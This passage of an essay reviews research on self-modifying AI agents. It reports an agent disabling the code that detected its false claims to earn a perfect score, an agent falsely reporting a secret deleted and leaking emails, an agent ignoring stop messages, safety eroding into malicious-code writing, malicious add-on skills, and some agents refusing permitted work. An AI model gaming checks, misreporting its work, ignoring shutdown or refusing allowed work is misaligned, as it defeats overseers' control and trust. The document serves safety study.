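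The agents did fail in other ways. One called Ash gave someone who was not its owner a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with that person. To protect a secret, Ash also wiped its own email setup, then reported that the secret was gone, although the message was still on the server. OpenClaw's founder objects on the project's blog that the researchers had disabled guardrails and exposed the agents to strangers, when the software is meant to serve one trusted person per agent. His objection affects how often ordinary users would see such failures, but the failures still came from obeying the wrong people and misjudging consequences, and could have happened in an agent that never produced anything new.

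The inbox case is better documented than most anecdotes, but it rests on one person's account. Willison (2026) reproduced the original post by Summer Yue, the user, with a description of the screenshots. Yue, director of alignment at Meta, had used the agent successfully on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software condensed the agent's memory and lost the instruction to wait for approval. Yue sent three messages telling the agent to stop, then ran to the computer to end the process by hand. The AI Incident Database lists the case as *Incident 1542* (2026), based on a Business Insider story about Yue's report.

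Losing an instruction this way is an ordinary reliability fault that could affect any agent with a limited working memory, including one that does the same job every day. Developers could prevent it by storing such instructions where the software never condenses them, or by making the email program itself require approval for deletions. In their 2025 version, Sheth and colleagues classify agents as "traditional" unless they are open-ended, even if they act autonomously and keep adapting. Nothing in Yue's account suggests that this agent was producing a stream of novel and learnable artifacts.

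The case does support their point about certification in a more limited way. Yue's test succeeded on the small inbox, but the result didn't carry over to the real one because it held more email. An open-ended system would keep creating such changes by itself, and people would be less likely to notice each one.

Sheth and colleagues also refer to 512 vulnerabilities in ClawHub, a catalogue of add-on skills for OpenClaw. However, Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched*, which they cite, attributes that number to an audit of the OpenClaw agent itself and rates eight of the vulnerabilities as critical. The catalogue's problem was malicious skills. In less than a week in early 2026, attackers published more than 230 of them there and on the code-sharing site GitHub, and users downloaded them thousands of times. In a shared catalogue, as in an archive, one bad entry can spread to everything built on it.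 But people planted these entries on purpose, so the episode is evidence about poor moderation and provides little evidence about open-ended search.

### How far the demand goes

The title of the 2026 version makes safety a condition of deployment, and in the abstract Sheth and colleagues ask researchers to examine the risks before large-scale deployment. In the body, they go beyond this and want the risks addressed before further development, but they deny that development should be broadly constrained. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen, where one of them, Sahar Abdelnabi, works, describes the message more mildly in *What If AI Never Stops Learning?*, saying that safety research must advance alongside capabilities. This is close to the position of Hughes and colleagues.

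These statements fit together best if the demand concerns deployment alone. Even then, developers cannot finish the safety work first, because the paper argues that no test result lasts. They can have a working process for managing risk ready, with people who monitor the system, repeated tests, and a way to shut it down that does not depend on its cooperation. Yue's messages went to the agent itself, which carried on regardless. Developers can check before release whether a shutdown works from outside the agent, whatever the agent later learns to do. In their 2025 version, Sheth and colleagues also want governments to require audits of "sufficiently capable" open-ended systems, but they do not say how capable that is.

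Sheth and colleagues doubt that open-ended systems will regulate themselves, as some people hope. They argue that ultimately only humans can define what counts as safe, and that even well-meaning agents can push one another into doing harm. The lab study offers some support for their doubts. Its agents passed unsafe practices on to one another. After Ash wiped its email, an outside agent put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials, even though the person whose secret was involved had asked for the deletion.

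Others think nobody could enforce safety rules on open-ended systems because such systems are inherently uncontrollable. Sheth and colleagues accept that no set of rules will cover every unsafe behaviour but argue that rules can still prevent some failures. That is a good reason to have rules where the remaining failures are survivable. But if a system could do irreversible harm and were beyond control, that would be an argument against deploying it at all.

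## What experiments on self-modifying agents show

The two positions disagree partly about facts, and researchers have begun to build self-modifying agents that provide some evidence. The experiments bear on whether open-ended search causes failures beyond ordinary specification gaming, whether an agent stays safe as it keeps changing, and whether an automatic check could decide which changes to accept.

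### Gaming inside an open-ended search

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was beneficial. For most real changes, nobody can produce such a proof. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test. Their system begins with an archive containing one coding agent, a program that gives a language model tools for reading, writing and running code. In each round, the system picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. A fixed procedure uses the agent's test logs to propose an improvement, which the agent writes into its own code without changing the language model. The system then tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it still runs and can still edit code.

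After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20 percent for the first agent. On another coding benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. A variant of the system that kept no archive and always built on the latest agent did worse. Two of the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

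Zhang and colleagues then used the same loop to try to fix a safety problem. When its input was very long, the language model tended to invent results for tests it had never run. Over 150 rounds, the researchers scored each new agent on three tasks. An agent could earn up to 1 point per task for avoiding false claims and, if it made none, up to 1 more for actually using its tools. One agent averaged 1.67 without gaming the score. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its line of descent, without solving the problem. It had disabled the part of the code that let the scoring function detect false claims, despite an instruction to leave that part alone.

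The agents could not see the scoring functions while they modified themselves. Zhang and colleagues found that this made gaming less frequent but did not prevent it. They also ran every agent in an isolated environment with strict time limits, restricted the changes to the agent's own code, and monitored both the scores and the changes. These safeguards limited what an agent could damage, but people still had to notice that the perfect score was false. The archive made this easier because it recorded each agent's ancestry and changes, and the fault lay in a single edit that a person could read.

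The score was fixed throughout the trial, so this is specification gaming inside an open-ended search. The trial provides no evidence about what happens when a search has no clear objective, which is the situation that worried Ecoffet and colleagues most. It also did not include a version without an archive, so it does not show whether open-ended search made gaming more or less likely.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents edit more of the self-improvement loop. In the earlier system, people wrote the procedure that turned test logs into proposals, and agents could not change it. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that performs tasks and another that proposes and makes changes. It can edit both parts, so it can change how it improves itself. Clune worked on both systems and expects the benefits of such research to outweigh its risks.

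To test whether hyperagents had become better at making improvements, the researchers took the part that makes changes from hyperagents that had run on paper reviewing and robot training. They let it work for 50 rounds on a basic agent for a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The best resulting agent's accuracy rose by 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the original change-making part typically produced no gain. Some of the 0.62 gain came from learning to answer in the required format, since format errors had given the basic agent a score of zero.

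The tests, the task data, the language model and the number of rounds remained fixed, partly to stop agents from gaming the evaluation. In the main experiments, so did the rule for choosing parents, which shows how an archive can spread a gamed result. It gives each agent the weight

w = 1/(1 + n) × 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − m)))

where a is the agent's score, n is the number of its working children, and m is the average of the three highest scores in the archive. Suppose one agent has gamed its way to 0.9 and the next two have honest scores of 0.6, so that m is 0.7. If none of them has children, the weights are 0.88 for the gamed agent and 0.27 for each honest one, and the system picks the gamed agent more than three times as often as either of the others. After three children its weight is only 0.22. But those children inherit its code, and if the trick still works they start with high scores and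 no children of their own. A search that kept only the top scorer would do worse still, because it would build on the gamed agent every time and lose the honest ones.

Hyperagents sometimes corrected their own mistakes. In one case, a paper-reviewing agent accepted 99 percent of papers and was right only 49 percent of the time. The part of the agent that makes changes had acquired a check for such one-sided answers, and accuracy rose to 63 percent after a correction. The loop favoured fixing this mistake because it lowered the score, but would not favour fixing harm that left the score unchanged. Zhang and colleagues write that safety will increasingly depend on how faithfully the evaluation reflects what people want. They recommend human oversight and varied tests that developers refresh periodically. They also warn that these systems could change faster than people can audit them, and that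 sandboxes and controlled tests may become infeasible as the systems grow more capable.

### Safety under repeated change

Sheth and colleagues claim that nobody can certify an open-ended system once and for all. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for this by comparing agents before and after they improved themselves. It examines changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows to produce an answer).

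In the memory experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight model, worked through a set of programming problems three times and stored the strategies it had learned. In the workflow experiment, an algorithm rearranged an agent's steps over 20 rounds to raise its score on programming problems. The final workflow made three independent attempts and chose one. Neither process changed the underlying model or used harmful examples, but both made the agents more willing to write malicious code on request.

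| What changed | Result of harmful requests | Before | After | After a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Agent refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Attack succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Agent refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Attack succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

In the new workflow, which looked harmless, the step that chose among the three attempts tended to prefer the most detailed one. For a malicious request, that attempt could be the most harmful. The remedies in the table each recovered only part of the loss. They were short instructions that told the agent to treat memories as references and decide for itself, or to consider safety when choosing an answer.

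Safety could decline gradually or suddenly. Models that trained on tasks they had set themselves became steadily less safe over 200 training steps. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its rate before the self-set tasks. A simulated customer-service agent that learned through memory behaved stably until its safety collapsed at round 60 of 100, so a test at round 50 would have missed the collapse. In the ten rounds before it, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it came to associate refunds with good ratings.

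The results on tools show that agents were careless, but they are weaker evidence of decline because there was no earlier version for comparison. Across eight models, agents created or reused tools unsafely in 65.5 percent of cases on average. When Shao and colleagues offered agents useful software containing hidden malicious code, the best model refused it only 7.28 percent of the time, though an instruction to assess safety first raised this to 69 percent.

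The processes that improved these agents rewarded task performance but not safety. The study therefore shows that safety can erode when nobody selects for it. It does not show whether safety would persist if every new version also had to pass a safety test.

In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made safety part of the test. They had language models repeatedly edit small programs, usually to make them use fewer resources. The programs also had to obey rules about permission, such as not acting for a user who had withdrawn consent. A separate log recorded what each program did, so a program could not pass by hiding an action or refusing to do anything.

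One program checked for permission before every action. A more efficient version stored the result and checked again only when the version number of the user's access token changed. It passed every test. The service later began to let one permission depend on another. Withdrawing a permission then also cancelled any that depended on it, but the version number didn't change, so the more efficient program kept acting on cancelled permissions.

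The researchers introduced such changes in 72 separate histories, each after four generations of editing by one of three language models. Of the 24 programs edited by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 became unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to stop doing work that they were allowed to do, while Qwen3 Coder's remained correct. All 72 original programs still worked because they asked for permission every time. The researchers also tested the last program in each history to have passed the complete old tests. Under the new rules, 20 of those 72 were unsafe, which directly supports the claim that a certificate can expire.

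Editors that continued from the current program repaired the failures by the next generation. But when the system chose programs from an archive by their old scores, all 22 unsafe programs stayed in use until the experiment ended six generations later. Retesting each program before running it removed all the unsafe ones, while retesting only the programs used as starting points for edits did not change which programs were running.

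Old scores also kept unsafe programs in use in tests with archive and selection code from the Darwin Gödel Machine and OpenEvolve, a similar open-source system. Across 48 histories, 22 unsafe programs stayed in use through 100 rounds of editing, although every affected archive contained a correct alternative. This is the best evidence so far that an archive can add a failure of its own, because the editors had already repaired the fault and the stored scores kept the faulty version running. Ranking the same archives by current tests produced a program that was correct on those tests in all 48 histories. However, six of these 48 programs still acted without permission in new combinations of events that the tests had not covered.

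A program could stay unsafe even after tests detected a failure. Sometimes the current program and both proposed replacements failed the tests, and one common rule in that case is to keep the current program. In all 14 such cases where the researchers compared this rule with returning to the original program, keeping the current program left it unsafe, while returning to the original restored safety.

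Repair also worked better when editors started from the original program than from the failed code. Of 42 failed programs, 14 were still unsafe after six generations when editors worked on the failed code, compared with one when they worked on the original. The difference was largest for Qwen3 Coder, while more capable editors repaired most failures either way. In the main experiment, systems that applied the full tests from the beginning, or returned to an earlier version that passed the current tests, ended with correct programs and still cut running costs by more than 43 percent on average, excluding testing.

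Zhang and colleagues' remedies work when people know that the rules have changed, can write suitable new tests and have a correct program to fall back on. When another rule change made every stored program incorrect, the only protection was to pause until an editor produced a correct one. The developers of an open-ended system might meet none of those three conditions, and the system's original version might be unable to do the work that the latest one does.

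### What an automatic check can decide

All these systems depend on a test to decide which changes to keep. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) proves a limit on what any such test can do. The theorem concerns a test V that takes a current program p and a proposed replacement q, and always finishes with a verdict. A program's score J is 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when run on the input 0, and 0 otherwise. The replacement is an improvement if J(q) > J(p). The theorem states that no test can both accept every improvement and reject every non-improvement.

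To prove this, suppose that a perfect check V exists, and let p be a program that outputs 0, so that J(p) = 0. Now build a program q that runs V on the pair (p, q) and does the opposite of what the verdict implies:

- If V accepts q, then q outputs 0.
- If V rejects q, then q outputs 1.

Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, lets a program refer to its own code in this way. If V accepts q, then J(q) = 0 and V has accepted a non-improvement. If V rejects q, then J(q) = 1 and V has rejected an improvement. V is wrong in both cases, so no perfect check exists.

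The result is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which says that no program can decide any non-trivial property of what other programs compute. The argument works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, as long as some program scores higher than another, so it also covers safety scores. Randomness does not help a check that must be right at least two thirds of the time on every input. Hiding the check makes it harder to build a program that defeats it, but such a program still exists.

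A check can still avoid accepting any bad change if it is allowed to miss some improvements. The simplest such check rejects every change. A more useful one would accept a change only if it came with a valid proof of improvement, as in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. Moser and colleagues show that a check of this kind must miss infinitely many real improvements. For safety, accepting a dangerous change is usually worse than missing a good one, so the theorem does not rule out the most important guarantee, which is that no dangerous change will be accepted. However, a fully automatic system with that guarantee has to give up some progress. The theorem does not apply to a check that consults a person.

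Developers can also avoid the problem by limiting how long each program may run and how many proposals the check must consider, so that the check can test every proposal. The self-referential program no longer works, because it would have to run the whole check, which takes longer than the program's time limit. But the guarantee then covers only the score that programs achieve within the time limit.

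This gap can grow with every update. Suppose a program solves all ten tasks in a test, but too slowly to get credit for any. An update makes it fast on one task and breaks it on another, so its measured score rises from 0 to 1 while the number of tasks it can solve at any speed falls from ten to nine. After five such updates, the measured score is 5 and the program can solve only five tasks. Accepting each update was correct by the measured score, but an occasional test with a longer time limit would expose the loss.

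The Darwin Gödel Machine's false perfect score was a case of specification gaming, which can occur without self-reference. The theorem does not explain the score, because this system also tested agents within fixed limits.

### Two experiments on predictability and control

In 2020, Ecoffet and colleagues proposed experiments that would measure more directly how well people can predict and control an open-ended search. In one, researchers would run a search for a fixed time, copy it into several runs with different random seeds, and measure how far the copies diverge. If the copies stayed similar, developers could run one ahead in a sandbox to see roughly what the original would do, but if they diverged widely, testing one would reveal little about the others.

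Such an experiment could also measure unpredictability. If the artifacts are numbers and the error is squared distance, half the average squared distance between two copies equals the lowest expected error any observer could achieve when predicting from the moment of the split. In the random walk with steps of variance 1, two copies that split at time 10 have an expected squared distance of 20 at time 20, so the best possible prediction has an expected error of 10, as given earlier. Researchers could estimate this limit without finding the best possible observer.

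The branches in the permission experiments also shared their early generations, but they then followed different rules, so the differences between them show the effects of those rules more than chance. A side experiment in *Hyperagents* used five separate runs that began by choosing parents at random and allowed the agents to rewrite the selection rule. Within the first few rounds, every run had produced a version of the upper confidence bound, a known method that balances options that have done well against those that have had few trials. This suggests some regularity, although the method was probably in the language model's training data. Not every run went on to find a strong rule, and on average the rewritten rules did no better than the one people had designed.

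The other proposal from Ecoffet and colleagues is to search for wanted solutions without ever evaluating forbidden ones. In a simple version, the search would look for as many different ways of moving a robot as possible without trying any movement that crashes into a wall. In a harder version, the search would be given lists of wanted and forbidden categories, and would have to find good solutions in every wanted category and none in the forbidden ones. Researchers would measure how much extra computation this took.

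This requirement is stricter than those in the experiments above, which run a program to determine whether to reject it. Running a faulty coding agent in a sandbox does little damage, but discovering a dangerous virus may itself be harmful. To avoid that harm, a search system would have to assess untried artifacts by their resemblance to earlier ones, which is least reliable for the most novel artifacts.
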